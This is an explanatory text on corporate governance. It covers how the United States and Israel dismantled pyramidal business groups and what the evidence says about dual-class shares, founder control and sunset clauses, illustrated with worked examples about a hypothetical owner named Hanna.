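The old families may have lasted partly because the government protected them from competition, so their survival does not prove that they are good owners. Peter Högfeldt argued in 2005, in *The History and Politics of Corporate Ownership in Sweden*, that politics had entrenched them. The Social Democrats, who governed Sweden for most of the twentieth century after 1932, wanted large, stable industrial companies that would keep jobs in the country. They accepted extra votes and pyramids, and their taxes favoured established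 companies that financed themselves from retained profits and debt. New entrepreneurs found it harder to build up capital and challenge the old owners.

Gilson and Högfeldt could both be right, since a protected owner may still monitor managers well. Swedish evidence alone can't show how much each factor matters, because the same courts, tax rules and political history have shaped nearly all the large companies. A country that changed its rules on pyramids but kept most of its other institutions the same would provide a better test.

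## What happened when the United States and Israel acted against pyramids?

The United States and Israel both passed laws meant to break up pyramids, and most of the pyramids in each country then disappeared. The United States began in 1935, during the Great Depression, and Israel in 2013. Neither case shows clearly what such laws can do, because each government changed several rules at once and many of the groups were already struggling with debt.

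### The utility pyramids

By the late 1920s, pyramids controlled most of the American electricity industry. Local power companies were small and struggled to raise money, so a holding company could buy control of many of them and sell its own shares and bonds to the public. Bank and Cheffins (2010), in *The Corporate Pyramid Fable*, explain why the holding companies did not absorb the companies they controlled. A controlling block cost less than a whole company, and about a third of the states had no general law allowing full mergers. State regulators also supervised the local companies but usually not the holding companies above them.

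By 1932, three groups controlled 45 percent of US electricity generation, according to Morck's *How to Eliminate Pyramidal Business Groups* (2005). Some pyramids had as many as ten layers between top and bottom.

Samuel Insull, a Chicago utility executive, built the third-largest utility group. His holding companies bought control of weaker local utilities and collected dividends and management fees from them. One of these, Middle West Utilities, controlled 116 companies in 1932, 11 of them listed. *The Great Pyramids of America* (Kandel, Kosenko and colleagues, 2013; final version published 2019) reports this count.

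Such fees could be a form of tunneling that customers paid for. Regulators set electricity prices to cover a utility's costs plus a fixed profit. If a holding company overcharged a utility by $100,000 for engineering advice, the utility could recover the money through its customers' bills. In 1928 the Federal Trade Commission called the pyramids "frequently a menace to the investor or the consumer or both".

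Heavy borrowing made the pyramids fragile. Suppose a power company pays $1 million a year in dividends. A holding company owns half its shares and receives $500,000. After paying $300,000 in interest on its own bonds, it has $200,000 left for its shareholders. A second holding company owns half of the first, so it receives $100,000, and it owes $60,000 in interest. If the power company cuts its dividend by 40 percent, the first holding company receives only the $300,000 it owes in interest. This leaves no dividend for the second holding company, which defaults on its interest.

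Insull's group, which had borrowed heavily, collapsed in the early 1930s. Its companies had been supporting one another financially, so they failed together. Many other utility holding companies went bankrupt over the next six years.

### Four measures

President Franklin Roosevelt thought antitrust law was too weak to deal with pyramidal business groups. Antitrust cases usually concern competition within one industry, while a large group might have moderate positions in many. His administration therefore targeted the pyramid structure.

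The Public Utility Holding Company Act of 1935 allowed a holding company to own a second holding company, but the second could not own a third. Researchers describe this as a limit of two or three layers, depending on how they count. A group also had to operate only one type of utility in one connected area. The Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC), the new stock market regulator, could order groups to sell any holdings that did not fit these limits.

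The industry fought the Act in court. Bank and Cheffins count 58 cases against it and about 200 injunctions that stopped the SEC from enforcing it. The SEC began serious enforcement only in 1940. By 1944 the groups had sold just 22 percent of the assets involved. The Supreme Court settled the matter in the SEC's favour in 1946, and the reorganisations were almost complete by the early 1950s. Congress repealed the Act in 2005.

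The second measure was a tax on dividends that one company pays to another. Most countries exempt such dividends when the receiving company has a large enough stake, because the company that earned the profit has already paid tax on it. The United States had done the same since 1918. From 1936, companies had to count 15 percent of these dividends as taxable income. With a corporate tax rate of 15 percent, they paid 2.25 percent of each dividend in tax.

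This tax applies again at every level of a pyramid. In 2002, the American rate was 7 percent for stakes between 20 and 80 percent. If Hanna adds a third holding company, Bay Holdings, to the chain above Northbank, and her share of Northbank's dividend is $100 before any tax on dividends, Coast pays $7 at that rate and passes on $93. Harbour pays $6.51 and passes on $86.49. Bay pays $6.05, which leaves Hanna $80.44 before her own income tax.

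If t is the tax on each dividend and n the number of companies that receive it on the way up, the fraction lost is

1 − (1 − t)ⁿ.

| Tax on each dividend | Lost over one layer | Lost over three layers | Lost over ten layers |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2.25% (1936) | 2.3% | 6.6% | 20.4% |
| 14% (early 1940s) | 14% | 36.4% | 77.9% |
| 7% (2002) | 7% | 19.6% | 51.6% |

A group can put off the tax by keeping profits in the lower companies. But then the owner at the top receives no income, and the lower companies have more spare cash to waste, which was the problem in Sweden.

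The third measure restricted joint tax returns, which had let closely affiliated companies use one company's losses to reduce the tax on another's profits. Congress added a surcharge to these returns in 1932 and abolished them in 1934 for nearly every industry except railroads. A Treasury lawyer described to the Senate in 1935 a group of about 270 companies whose joint returns had shown no tax due for five years, although the group had reported profits to its shareholders. Morck points out that joint returns were open only to companies with at least 95 percent common ownership, so many companies in pyramids could not have used them. But joint returns also protected a group from the new dividend tax, as they did for railroads until 1942.

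Congress also made it cheaper to simplify a corporate group. From 1935, a parent company could absorb a subsidiary it controlled without paying capital gains tax.

The Investment Company Act of 1940 barred companies whose assets were mainly shares in other companies from helping to manage those companies, trading with them on special terms or borrowing heavily. It exempted utility and railroad holding companies, as well as any holding company that owned more than half of each company it controlled. A company like Sweden's Investor AB, which helps to run businesses in which it has 10 or 20 percent of the capital, would have had to change how it worked.

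### Did the tax end the pyramids?

Morck gives the dividend tax most of the credit for the decline of American pyramids. He compared more than thirty countries in 1997 and found that only the United States effectively taxed dividends between companies. Only the United States and Britain had no business group among their ten largest listed companies. He also used a 1937 study listing 30 large American companies that had recently eliminated holding companies, seven of which gave the tax changes as a reason.

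Britain got rid of its pyramidal groups without such a tax, which weakens the comparison. Morck attributes this to a 1968 rule requiring anyone who acquires 30 percent of a listed company to offer to buy the rest. A parent must then either own the whole subsidiary or risk losing control of it to a bidder.

Bank and Cheffins dispute the American part of the argument. Of the 30 companies in the 1937 study, they found only seven that belonged to a group with partly owned listed companies, and six of those were utilities. Some had begun to reorganise before the tax existed, and three gave the Holding Company Act as a reason.

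Bank and Cheffins then checked whether companies had sold their stakes in other companies after the tax began. At the end of 1935, SEC filings showed 424 cases in which one company owned at least 10 percent of another's common stock. Over the next three years, the owners sold enough shares to drop out of the filings in only 40 cases. About 80 percent of the stakes did not change in 1936, and the proportion was higher in the following two years. They think the tax was too small to matter, since it took 0.57 percent of corporate profits in 1937.

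They also doubt that there were many pyramids to break up. Among the 200 largest non-financial companies in 1929, Berle and Means had found pyramids in 14 of 52 utilities but only 7 of 42 railroads and 10 of 106 industrial companies.

Kandel and colleagues reconstructed the groups from investors' manuals. Starting with the same 200 companies, they traced the owners above them and the companies below them for six years between 1926 and 1950. They defined a group as three or more listed companies controlled by the same owner. The table gives figures from the 2019 version of their study, as reported in Hamdani, Kosenko and Yafeh (2020), *Regulatory Measures to Dismantle Pyramidal Business Groups*.

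| Year | Groups that families controlled | Groups with no controlling owner at the top | Companies in all groups | Groups' share of non-financial corporate assets |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1926 | 12 | 9 | 791 | 27.5% |
| 1929 | 16 | 13 | 1,442 | 40.2% |
| 1932 | 13 | 13 | 1,506 | 55.2% |
| 1937 | 11 | 14 | 1,245 | 46.2% |
| 1940 | 10 | 18 | 1,012 | 45.4% |
| 1950 | 4 | 13 | 321 | 9.3% |

These figures contradict part of each earlier account. Groups held more than half of all non-financial corporate assets in 1932, so they were economically important. Most of their decline came after 1940, rather than soon after 1935 as Morck had believed. This timing also explains why Bank and Cheffins found so little selling between 1936 and 1938.

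People disagree about how common pyramids were partly because they define them differently. Berle and Means asked how each large company's ultimate owner controlled it. Kandel and colleagues counted every company in a group, including wholly owned subsidiaries. In about half of their groups, no family or other large shareholder controlled the company at the top, and the average controlling stake in a listed company below it was around 70 percent. Many of these groups therefore had a much smaller wedge than the Wallenbergs' or Samsung's. The true wedges may have been somewhat larger, since the calculation covers only each company's main class of common stock.

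The late timing means the tax could have mattered. By the early 1940s it had risen to about 14 percent, six times the rate that Bank and Cheffins considered too small to matter. Dividends between companies fell from a peak in 1935 to a negligible share of all dividends by the end of the 1940s. Groups also changed their structure in ways that reduced the tax. From 1942 a parent company paid no tax on dividends from a subsidiary if it owned at least 85 percent. In the groups that survived to 1950, the average controlling stake rose from 66 percent in 1940 to about 75 percent, and the average number of layers fell from 2.8 to 2.2.

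The evidence on the Holding Company Act's effects is more direct, because the SEC published the names of the companies it affected. They made up 13 percent of all companies that left groups between 1937 and 1950, and 35 percent of the listed companies that left. The average utility group had four layers in 1940 and two in 1950. But most groups were not in utilities, so the Act cannot have been the main cause of the overall decline of groups.

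The effect of the Investment Company Act is harder to detect. None of the groups appears on the SEC's list of companies it acted against under this law. By 1950, however, the average controlling stake in every remaining group was above the 50 percent needed for an exemption. Antitrust law seems to have had little effect. Of 640 cases in the 1940s, only 15 involved companies in these groups.

Kandel and colleagues conclude that the measures worked together, and that Roosevelt's repeated election victories convinced business leaders that nobody would soon reverse them. This is the most plausible account, but their data cannot show how much each measure contributed, because the tax rose, the courts began to enforce the Holding Company Act, and the Investment Company Act took effect within about two years of one another.

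It is also unclear how much outside investors gained. Kandel and colleagues cite Paul Mahoney's finding that utility shares fell on news that made the Holding Company Act more likely to pass, so investors evidently expected it to cost them money. They also cite Francisco Pérez-González's finding that companies performed better after utility groups had to sell them. Both findings could be right, since investors may have feared years of litigation and forced sales, or underestimated the benefits.

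The typical large American company now owns its subsidiaries outright and has no controlling shareholder, so its outside investors face the older problem of managers who own little of the company.

### Israel's groups before the law

Israel's groups were much younger than the American ones. Most developed in the 1990s, when the government was selling state companies and a few families borrowed heavily to buy them. At their peak in 2007 and 2008, more than thirty groups controlled about 75 percent of the value of the Tel Aviv stock market, excluding companies also listed abroad. Hamdani and colleagues report that companies in these groups had relatively low growth, profits and research spending. Some groups also bought newspapers and television channels, apparently to influence public opinion.

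The largest group was IDB, headed by Nochi Dankner. It controlled Israel's biggest supermarket chain, a mobile phone company and a large insurer through several layers of companies, many of which had borrowed money. Like other groups, it had relied on easy credit, and the financial crisis of 2007 and 2008 sharply reduced the value of many groups' investments. By 2013 IDB was close to failing, and Dankner lost control of it to new owners. It was on the verge of bankruptcy again in 2020.

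These troubles affected people who had never chosen to invest in a pyramid, because pension funds had bought the groups' shares and bonds. Some of the largest groups asked the government for a bailout, and it refused. In 2010 the government appointed a committee of officials and regulators to study the concentration of economic power. The following year, mass protests broke out over the cost of living, including high prices in industries that the groups dominated.

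The committee first proposed keeping the pyramids but giving outside investors more power over them, for example by requiring special majorities in some shareholder votes. In its final report in 2012, it recommended limiting the pyramids themselves.

### The 2013 law

Israel's Law for Promotion of Competition and Reduction of Concentration had three main parts. It limited pyramids to three layers by 2017 and to two by the end of 2019. It gave large groups until the end of 2019 to choose between financial businesses, such as banks and insurers, and non-financial ones. It also required officials to consider a buyer's power in the whole economy, not only in one industry, when they sold state assets or made other regulatory decisions. Regulators separately restricted how much banks and other financial institutions could lend to a single group, and how much a buyer could borrow against the shares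 of the company it was acquiring.

The limit on layers has a large effect on α. If Hanna owned half the shares at each of five levels, her share of the cash flow at the bottom would be 3.1 percent, and she would sacrifice up to $31 of that company's value for each dollar of private benefit. With two levels, her share would be 25 percent and she would sacrifice up to $3. An owner who can keep control with less than half the shares can still have an α below 25 percent with two levels.

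Only listed companies and private companies with publicly traded bonds count as layers, which gives owners a simple way to comply. Suppose Hanna sits at the top of a pyramid of three listed companies, Harbour, Coast and Northbank, and this is one layer too many. Harbour can buy out Coast's other shareholders and take Coast off the stock exchange. That leaves two listed layers, and Hanna still controls all three companies. Her share of Northbank's cash flow rises from 12.5 to 25 percent.

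Hamdani and colleagues followed the groups until the final deadline.

| | Before the reform | End of 2019 |
|---|---|---|
| Groups with at least three listed companies | 34 (2008) | 13 |
| Listed companies in groups | 114 (2012) | 72 |
| Groups' share of stock market value | Over 70% (2010) | About 30% |
| Layers in the tallest pyramids | Five or more | Two |

The law directly affected 37 listed companies, 28 because of the limit on layers and 9 because of the separation of finance from other business. In 21 cases the owner complied by delisting a company or merging it with another in the group. The same families kept control of the same businesses, but with more of their own money in them and fewer outside investors. The investors who left received cash for their shares, but an owner with several years to comply could wait until the price was low.

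Most owners who sold companies to outsiders after 2013 were in financial trouble, and in several cases creditors took over. A few larger companies changed hands because of the rule on finance. Paz, an oil company, ended up with no controlling shareholder, and private equity funds bought the insurer Phoenix.

The law did not cause the whole decline. Some of it happened before 2013, and heavily indebted groups would have shrunk anyway once banks stopped lending to them so freely. The disappearance of tall pyramids is easier to attribute to the law, since solvent owners had no other obvious reason to remove layers just before the deadline.

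There is less evidence on how the reform affected the economy. Hamdani and colleagues count groups and companies but do not estimate the effect on investment or prices. They note that the remaining groups are smaller and compete with one another in fewer markets. Companies that meet in many markets can more easily avoid competing, because each can punish the other's price cuts in another market. The reduced overlap is therefore a reason to expect more competition, but it does not show that competition increased.

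### Which measures worked?

Hamdani and colleagues compare these two reforms with earlier ones in Japan and Korea. In Japan, the American occupation authorities seized the family groups' shares after the Second World War and dissolved their holding companies by 1950, but companies and banks soon began buying stakes in one another. After the 1997 crisis, the Korean government relied mainly on better disclosure and stronger boards, and the largest chaebols grew even larger relative to the economy.

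From these four cases they tentatively conjecture that governments need rules aimed directly at pyramids, and that general antitrust law and investor protection are not enough. They are cautious because four countries are a small sample and were not chosen at random. If the aim is to protect outside investors, the size of Korea's groups is also a poor measure of whether reform failed. Stronger boards could have reduced tunneling even while the groups grew, and much of that growth came from the success of companies such as Samsung Electronics.

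The speed of each reform depended heavily on the courts and on how long political support lasted. American groups took about fifteen years to disappear, partly because the utilities could delay enforcement. Israel removed its tall pyramids in six years, using fixed deadlines and a limit on layers that was easy to check. Such a limit leaves little to dispute, whereas a court reviewing a deal between affiliates has to decide what a fair price would have been. Israel reformed without a catastrophe like the Depression or a lost war, though the protests and the groups' defaults made the law much easier to pass.

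What replaced the pyramids depended on who could buy the shares. Japan left its large banks almost untouched, and they became important shareholders in the companies the families had lost. The United States and Israel limited the power of financial institutions over other companies, so banks did not take the families' place.

Dual-class shares remained another way to control companies in the United States. According to Kandel and colleagues, the SEC tried to use the Holding Company Act to stop companies in utility groups from issuing non-voting shares. In most other industries, founders could still issue shares with unequal votes, subject to stock exchange rules.

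## Have dual-class shares harmed investors in technology companies?

On average, outside investors in American technology companies with dual-class shares have earned more than investors in other newly listed technology companies. This does not show that the founders' extra votes helped investors, because the founders who can insist on extra votes may be the ones with the most promising companies.

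### The move into technology

The New York Stock Exchange refused to list companies whose shares had unequal votes from 1926 to 1986, although rival exchanges accepted them. According to *Dual Class Stock* (Fisch and Davidoff Solomon, 2023), many of the companies with such shares were family firms or publishers, such as the New York Times Company. Since 1994 the exchanges have let companies go public with several classes of shares, but they do not let a listed company reduce the votes of its existing shareholders.

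Adams and Ferreira find that about 10 percent of newly listed American companies had shares with unequal votes in 2000, and about 35 percent did in 2025. Ritter (2026), in *Initial Public Offerings*, reports a higher figure for 2025 of 41 percent (37 of 90 companies).

Both counts rely on Ritter's classification, but Adams and Ferreira leave out companies known as Up-Cs. In an Up-C, usually set up for tax reasons, the original owners keep their stake in a partnership that runs the business and get shares in the listed company that carry votes but no dividends. Ritter counts any company with two or more classes of shares. If eight of his 37 companies were Up-Cs, for example, leaving them out would give 29 of 82, or 35 percent. The two samples also differ in other ways, and with so few listings, a handful of companies can change the result by several percentage points.

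Until 2014, technology companies were no more likely than others to list with dual-class shares. Between 2013 and 2025, 38 percent of newly listed technology companies had them, compared with 23 percent of other newly listed companies. They are most common among the largest technology companies, so dual-class companies made up about 95 percent of the market value of newly listed technology companies from 2020 to 2022, and again in 2025.

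CLS Blue Sky Blog's *The Rise of Dual-Class Stock IPOs* (2021) attributes the increase mainly to founders' bargaining power. A founder who can easily raise money from private investors has less need to go public and can hold out for more votes. Adams and Ferreira describe evidence from software companies, which needed less capital once cloud computing spread after 2006 and became much more likely to go public under a founder's control. But bargaining power alone doesn't explain why founders ask for votes instead of a better price for their shares. They may want private benefits or to protect a plan they believe in.

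### SpaceX, Google and Meta

SpaceX, Elon Musk's rocket, satellite and AI company, went public in June 2026 in the largest share offering on record. The offering valued the company at $1.77 trillion. It raised $85.7 billion, according to SpaceX's *Space Exploration Technologies Corp. Announces Closing of Initial Public Offering* (2026). The public's Class A shares have one vote each, and the insiders' Class B shares have ten. According to Adams and Ferreira, Musk holds about 42 percent of the cash-flow rights and more than 80 percent of the votes.

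Some of those votes come from shares that Musk has not yet earned. SpaceX's *S-1/A*, a prospectus filed before the offering, lists 1.3 billion Class B shares that he can already vote but will keep only if the company meets certain targets. To earn all of the first billion, he must raise SpaceX's market value to $7.5 trillion and establish a permanent colony of at least a million people on Mars. The rest depend partly on building huge data centres in space. Together, the unearned shares carry about a fifth of all the votes.

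SpaceX's Class B shareholders elect 51 percent of the directors, and only they can remove Musk as chief executive or chairman. Musk has most of the Class B votes, so he can be removed only if he votes for it, as fund overseers complained in a letter that Fortune (2026) describes. Lucian Bebchuk called the rule "not common" in the Miami Herald's *SpaceX filing grants Elon Musk unprecedented governance control*, because boards can usually dismiss a chief executive.

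SpaceX's shareholders also cannot bring a class action unless the company agrees. To sue on the company's behalf, a shareholder or group must hold 3 percent of the shares, worth about $53 billion at the offering valuation.

Google made this kind of founder control popular among technology companies when it went public in 2004. Its founders, Larry Page and Sergey Brin, said extra votes would let them pursue long-term plans without pressure to meet short-term financial targets. In 2014, Google issued non-voting shares as a dividend. The founders could sell these without losing votes, and the company could issue more of them to pay staff or buy other businesses.

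Facebook, now Meta, proposed a similar class in 2016 but dropped the plan the following year after shareholders sued. Non-voting shares issued after a company goes public raise a different problem from those Snap sold at its listing, because Snap's investors knew the terms when they bought, while Google's and Facebook's investors already owned their shares.

### Projects that look bad at first

The main argument for protecting a founder is that some good projects look like failures for years. Chemmanur and Jiao (2012) formally modeled this argument in *Dual Class IPOs*, which Adams and Ferreira review.

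Suppose Northbank has only ordinary shares. Hanna owns 20 percent of them, and running the company is worth $500,000 to her. She can replace her old ferries with similar ones, which would make the company worth $10 million, or build electric ferries, which would eventually make it worth $14 million. But there is a 50 percent chance that the electric ferries will look like a failure after a year, even though they would have worked. The other shareholders would then remove Hanna and cancel the project, leaving the company worth $8 million.

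With the ordinary ferries, Hanna gets $2 million from her shares and keeps a job worth $0.5 million to her, for a total of $2.5 million. With the electric ones, she gets either $3.3 million or $1.6 million, an average of $2.45 million, so she chooses the ordinary ferries. If nobody could remove her, the electric ferries would be worth $3.3 million to her, and she would build them. The outside investors' shares would then be worth $11.2 million instead of $8 million.

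In Chemmanur and Jiao's model, dual-class shares would also let an untalented founder keep her job while doing very little. Investors cannot observe talent directly, so they rely on the founder's reputation. Chemmanur and Jiao predict that founders with strong reputations will choose dual-class shares in industries where long projects are most valuable. This fits the concentration of these shares in founder-led technology companies, although the reason may simply be that founders have more bargaining power there.

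In *Corporate Control and Idiosyncratic Vision*, Goshen and Hamdani (2016) argue more broadly that a founder may want control in order to pursue plans whose value she cannot prove to investors in advance. Hanna might expect a new ferry route to create a tourist trade, while her investors look at the same figures and honestly disagree. If she has control, she can open the route anyway. If she is right, every shareholder gains in proportion to their shares, so her reason for wanting control need not be a private benefit.

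Investors who cannot verify a founder's long-term plan also cannot tell whether it is a mistake or a hobby. A Mars colony might one day be very profitable for SpaceX's shareholders, or they might be paying for Musk's personal ambition, and his votes let him continue the project in either case.

In *SpaceX's supervoting shares put a decades-old governance debate back in play*, Sonnenfeld and Tian (2026) defend dual-class shares by citing Alphabet (Google's parent company) and Warren Buffett's Berkshire Hathaway. They also argue that a dominant shareholder solves the problem Berle and Means described, in which managers who own little stock answer to nobody. But two famous successes are weak evidence about the typical dual-class company, and a controlling shareholder keeps managers in check for the other investors' benefit only if her own stake gives her a reason to.

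### Votes that outlast the stake

Bebchuk and Kastiel's central objection in *The Perils of Small Minority Controllers* is that this stake can shrink. A founder may own enough at first to be careful with the company's money, then sell most of her shares and keep control. A controller with 42 percent of the cash flow will sacrifice up to $1.38 of company value for each dollar of private benefit. At about 12 percent, Mark Zuckerberg's stake in Meta, the limit is just over $7.

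SpaceX's rules allow an extreme version of this. According to the share counts in SpaceX's *Prospectus for the public offering to retail investors* (2026) and its American filing, holders other than Musk will have fewer than 500 million Class B shares. Musk can vote 1.3 billion that he hasn't earned. He could therefore sell every share he has earned and still choose most of the board. The other shareholders could not remove him. The unearned shares would give him some interest in SpaceX's market value, but only if the company also built the colony or the space data centres.

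For now, Musk's large stake restrains him. Controllers' stakes are more likely to have shrunk enough to matter at older companies, which is why many critics want extra votes to expire.

### What share prices show

For *Extreme Governance*, Gompers, Ishii and Metrick (2010) assembled the first comprehensive data on American dual-class companies, covering 1995 to 2002. Insiders had on average about 60 percent of the votes and 40 percent of the cash-flow rights. Adams and Ferreira report that companies with a wider gap between insiders' votes and cash-flow rights generally had a lower Tobin's q. Within the dual-class group, q was higher where insiders had more of the cash-flow rights and lower where they had more of the votes.

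Gompers and his co-authors then tried to correct for the fact that companies choose their own share structures. The effect of voting rights almost disappeared, while the effect of cash-flow rights mostly remained. This would fit the theory that a small α, the controller's share of cash-flow rights, lowers a company's value. But the correction is doubtful because it relied partly on whether a company was named after a person, and a family's involvement may affect a company's value directly.

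These results concern price, but the same study found no reliable difference in investors' returns between dual-class companies and the rest of the market. *What's in a Vote?* (Smart, Thirumalai and Zutter, 2008) found something similar among 2,622 companies that went public in the 1990s, 253 of them with dual-class shares. The dual-class companies sold for less relative to their earnings, but their later returns were normal. The insiders had apparently paid for their extra votes by accepting a lower initial price.

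That may not apply to newer technology companies. The older samples contained many family and media businesses. More recently, young founder-led companies with dual-class shares have sold at a premium, which fades as they age. Investors who pay a premium get no discount to compensate them for whatever the founder later takes. Some may not even want a discount, and one investor in SpaceX told Bloomberg that he was "willing to overpay for it just to say I'm part of the thing".

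Lel, Netter and colleagues (2025), in *Dual‐Class Shares and Firm Valuation*, study how the whole stock market reacted to regulatory news, which avoids the problem of companies choosing their own share structures. Adjusted for risk, share prices rose when the news made dual-class shares less likely and fell when it made them more likely. Investors therefore seem to have expected these shares to do harm on average. But investors viewed them more favourably in companies that were well governed or did a lot of research, and Lel and colleagues conclude that a complete ban would reduce research and company value.

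These price reactions are better evidence of cause and effect than a comparison of valuations, but they show what investors expected rather than what happened to them. The reactions also come from companies that were already listed, whose shareholders may have feared losing votes they had paid for. Someone who buys into a new dual-class company knowing its terms does not face that risk.

### How controllers spend the company's money

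In *Agency Problems at Dual-Class Companies* (2009), Masulis, Wang and Xie studied how companies used their money. Their largest sample covered 503 American dual-class companies between 1995 and 2003, in which insiders had on average 67 percent of the votes and 39 percent of the cash-flow rights. They compared companies by the ratio of insiders' votes to their cash-flow rights.

When a company had a higher ratio, investors valued each extra dollar of its cash less, and its large capital investments added less to shareholder value. Its shares performed worse when it announced an acquisition, and it was less likely to abandon deals that the market disliked. It also paid its chief executive more. All four patterns were stronger where insiders had more than half of the votes.

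The theory predicts these kinds of decisions. Most of the results concern company value, because a poor acquisition or wasteful investment leaves less for everyone, including the controller. Excessive pay instead moves money from the shareholders to the chief executive. None of the results gives the total return that an outside investor earned.

Like other measures of the wedge, the ratio cannot separate the effect of extra votes from that of a small stake. Masulis, Wang and Xie also did not correct for endogeneity, because they thought no reliable method was available. Their data end in 2003, before Google went public.

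### What investors earned

Anderson, Ottolenghi and colleagues (2025), in *Control risk premium*, found that sophisticated investors hold most of the low-vote shares, which counts against the idea that founders mainly exploit people who don't understand the terms. Outside shareholders also earned more than the usual return for the risk they took. An earlier version of the study, covering large American companies from 2001 to 2017, found that this excess return was about 2.5 percentage points a year higher at dual-class family companies than at single-class companies without a controlling family.

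Unequal voting rights may have little to do with the extra return on dual-class shares. Founding families controlled 89 percent of the dual-class companies in the study, and single-class companies with family shareholders also had high returns. Among family companies alone, the extra return on dual-class shares is no longer statistically significant, as David Reeb, who co-wrote the study, explains in an article for the European Corporate Governance Institute.

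Anderson and colleagues interpret the higher returns as compensation for the risk of investing alongside a powerful family. Reeb adds that family companies' shares did 2.8 to 4.4 percentage points worse than others when their industries were in trouble. The study measures what investors earned and finds no harm on average. But the high returns could also mean that founders did better than investors expected, which might not happen again.

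Ritter gives the most direct figures for technology companies. He assumes that an investor buys at the end of the first day of trading and holds the shares for three years, or until the company leaves the exchange.

| Companies that went public from 1980 to 2024 | Number | Average return | Compared with the whole market | Compared with similar companies |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Technology, dual-class | 309 | 42.7% | +13.8 points | +18.6 points |
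| Technology, single-class | 3,025 | 19.7% | −15.4 points | −2.4 points |
| Other industries, dual-class | 615 | 22.9% | −17.1 points | −12.1 points |
| Other industries, single-class | 5,304 | 17.0% | −25.8 points | −13.8 points |

An investment of $10,000 in the average dual-class technology company grew to $14,270, or $1,380 more than the same amount in the whole market. The "similar companies" in the last column resemble the dual-class technology companies in market value and book-to-market ratio, but may be in other industries.

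The timing of the listings could distort the comparison, though it does not clearly favour either group. About 20 percent of the single-class technology companies went public in 1999 or 2000, just before technology shares crashed, compared with 13 percent of the dual-class ones. But 18 percent of the dual-class companies went public in 2021, before another steep fall, compared with only 2 percent of the single-class ones.

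A few huge successes can also raise the average substantially in a group of only 309 companies. The figures do not measure how the same companies would have performed with equal votes, and Google might have done well under either system. Three years is also too short to test Bebchuk and Kastiel's argument, because most founders will not yet have sold much of their stake.

### Do chief executives stay too long?

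If extra votes protect bad managers, chief executives of dual-class companies should keep their jobs longer, especially after poor results. Aran, Broughman and Pollman (2025) tested this in *CEO Turnover at Dual-Class Firms*. They followed 79 venture-backed dual-class companies that went public between 2002 and 2020, and matched each with two similar single-class companies.

The median chief executive stayed for 5.6 years after the listing at dual-class companies and 4.4 years at single-class companies. Adams and Ferreira report that acquisitions accounted for the entire difference. Buyers acquired 32 percent of the single-class companies and 16 percent of the dual-class ones. Apart from acquisitions, 7 to 8 percent of chief executives left each year in both groups. Poor performance explained 66 percent of departures at dual-class companies and 59 percent at single-class companies, a difference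 that could easily be due to chance in such a small sample.

This study measures job security, so it offers only indirect evidence about company value or investors' returns. Share prices rose after dual-class companies replaced their chief executives, but not after single-class companies did, which is a sign that some chief executives had stayed too long.

The lower rate of acquisitions may matter more to investors, because buyers usually pay more than the market price. If each acquisition brought shareholders a 30 percent premium, a 16-point difference in the acquisition rate would be worth about 5 percent of the average company's value. That would be a loss to investors only if the extra votes prevented the sales and the companies that stayed independent did not later become worth more than a buyer would have paid.

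Turnover figures also don't measure the power of founders who give up their executive positions but keep their votes, as Page and Brin did at Alphabet in 2019.

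## Do expiry dates and voting caps help?

A technology founder whose shares carry extra votes can keep control of a company long after selling most of the stake that gave her a reason to run it carefully. Companies and lawmakers have tried several remedies. A sunset clause ends the extra votes after a set time or event. Other rules cap the number of votes per share, suspend the extra votes for certain decisions, or give outside investors a vote of their own. Time limits are the hardest for a founder to avoid, but they may end her control too early.

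### One founder, several limits

Suppose Hanna takes Northbank public and keeps 30 percent of its shares. Her shares carry ten votes each and the public's carry one. Each year she sells 2.5 percent of the company's shares, and each share she sells becomes a one-vote share, so after ten years she owns 5 percent. The table also shows her votes if the law allowed only five votes per share.

| Years after listing | Hanna's stake (α) | Her votes at ten to one | Her votes at five to one | Loss she would accept for $1 of private benefit |
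|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 30% | 81% | 68% | $2.33 |
| 4 | 20% | 71% | 56% | $4.00 |
| 6 | 15% | 64% | 47% | $5.67 |
| 8 | 10% | 53% | 36% | $9.00 |
| 10 | 5% | 34% | 21% | $19.00 |

With ten votes per share, she keeps her majority for the first eight years, and the loss she would accept almost quadruples even though her wedge narrows from 51 to 43 percentage points. She loses her majority in the ninth year, when her stake falls below 9.1 percent. With five votes per share she would lose it in the sixth year, and with twenty she would never lose it.

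A seven-year sunset would cut her votes from 59 percent to 12.5 percent, matching her stake at that point. It would also end her extra votes on that date if she had never sold a share, even though a 30 percent stake would restrain her much more. A sunset tied to her stake avoids this problem, but one that takes effect when she falls below 10 percent comes only a few months before she would have lost her majority anyway. She could also stop selling at 10 percent and stay in control indefinitely.

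A clause that ends the extra votes when she dies or leaves might not take effect for decades. A transfer clause removes the extra votes only from shares she gives up, and the table already assumes such a clause. It also protects her, since no rival can buy ten-vote shares and use them against her.

Non-voting shares would get around the caps on votes. If Northbank gave its shareholders five non-voting shares for each share they owned, Hanna could sell all her non-voting shares, reduce her stake to 5 percent and still cast 81 percent of the votes. Limiting the number of non-voting shares may not be enough to prevent this. The OECD gives the example of a country that limits them to 25 percent of a company's capital. A company with 100 voting shares could issue 33 non-voting shares that each pay 27 times the ordinary dividend. The voting shareholders would then have all the votes but only about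 10 percent of the dividends.

Some rules let a founder keep her extra votes but restrict what she can use them for. Since a 2026 reform, Italy has suspended extra votes on certain shareholder decisions, such as a merger that would take the company off the stock exchange or a move of its legal seat abroad. On those decisions Hanna would have 30 percent of the votes from the first day and 5 percent after ten years. But she would still elect the board, and the board could order the ship bearing her family name.

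A separate vote by outside investors protects them regardless of Hanna's stake, but only on the matters it covers. If they had to approve every contract between Hanna and Northbank, they could reject the inflated rent on her pier. They would have no say over the ship, because Northbank would be buying it from someone else.

The equal-opportunity rule for takeovers matters only when Hanna sells control. For each dollar of premium the buyer pays her, it would also have to pay the other shareholders $2.33 if she owned 30 percent and $9 if she owned 10 percent. This added cost deters good buyers as well as bad ones.

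### Which sunsets take effect?

Kim and Michaely (2018), in *Sticking Around Too Long?*, examined 373 American companies that went public with dual-class shares between 1994 and 2015. About two-thirds had a sunset clause. In 212 companies the clause applied to transferred shares, and in 86 it took effect if the insiders' combined stake fell below a threshold. Only about 6 percent of the companies had a time limit.

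Of the 224 companies with a transfer or falling-stake clause, only 8 had merged their shares into a single class because of it. Time limits were much more effective. Of the 17 companies whose time limits had expired, 12 had merged their share classes, nine of them because of the limit. The other five had left the stock market before the date arrived.

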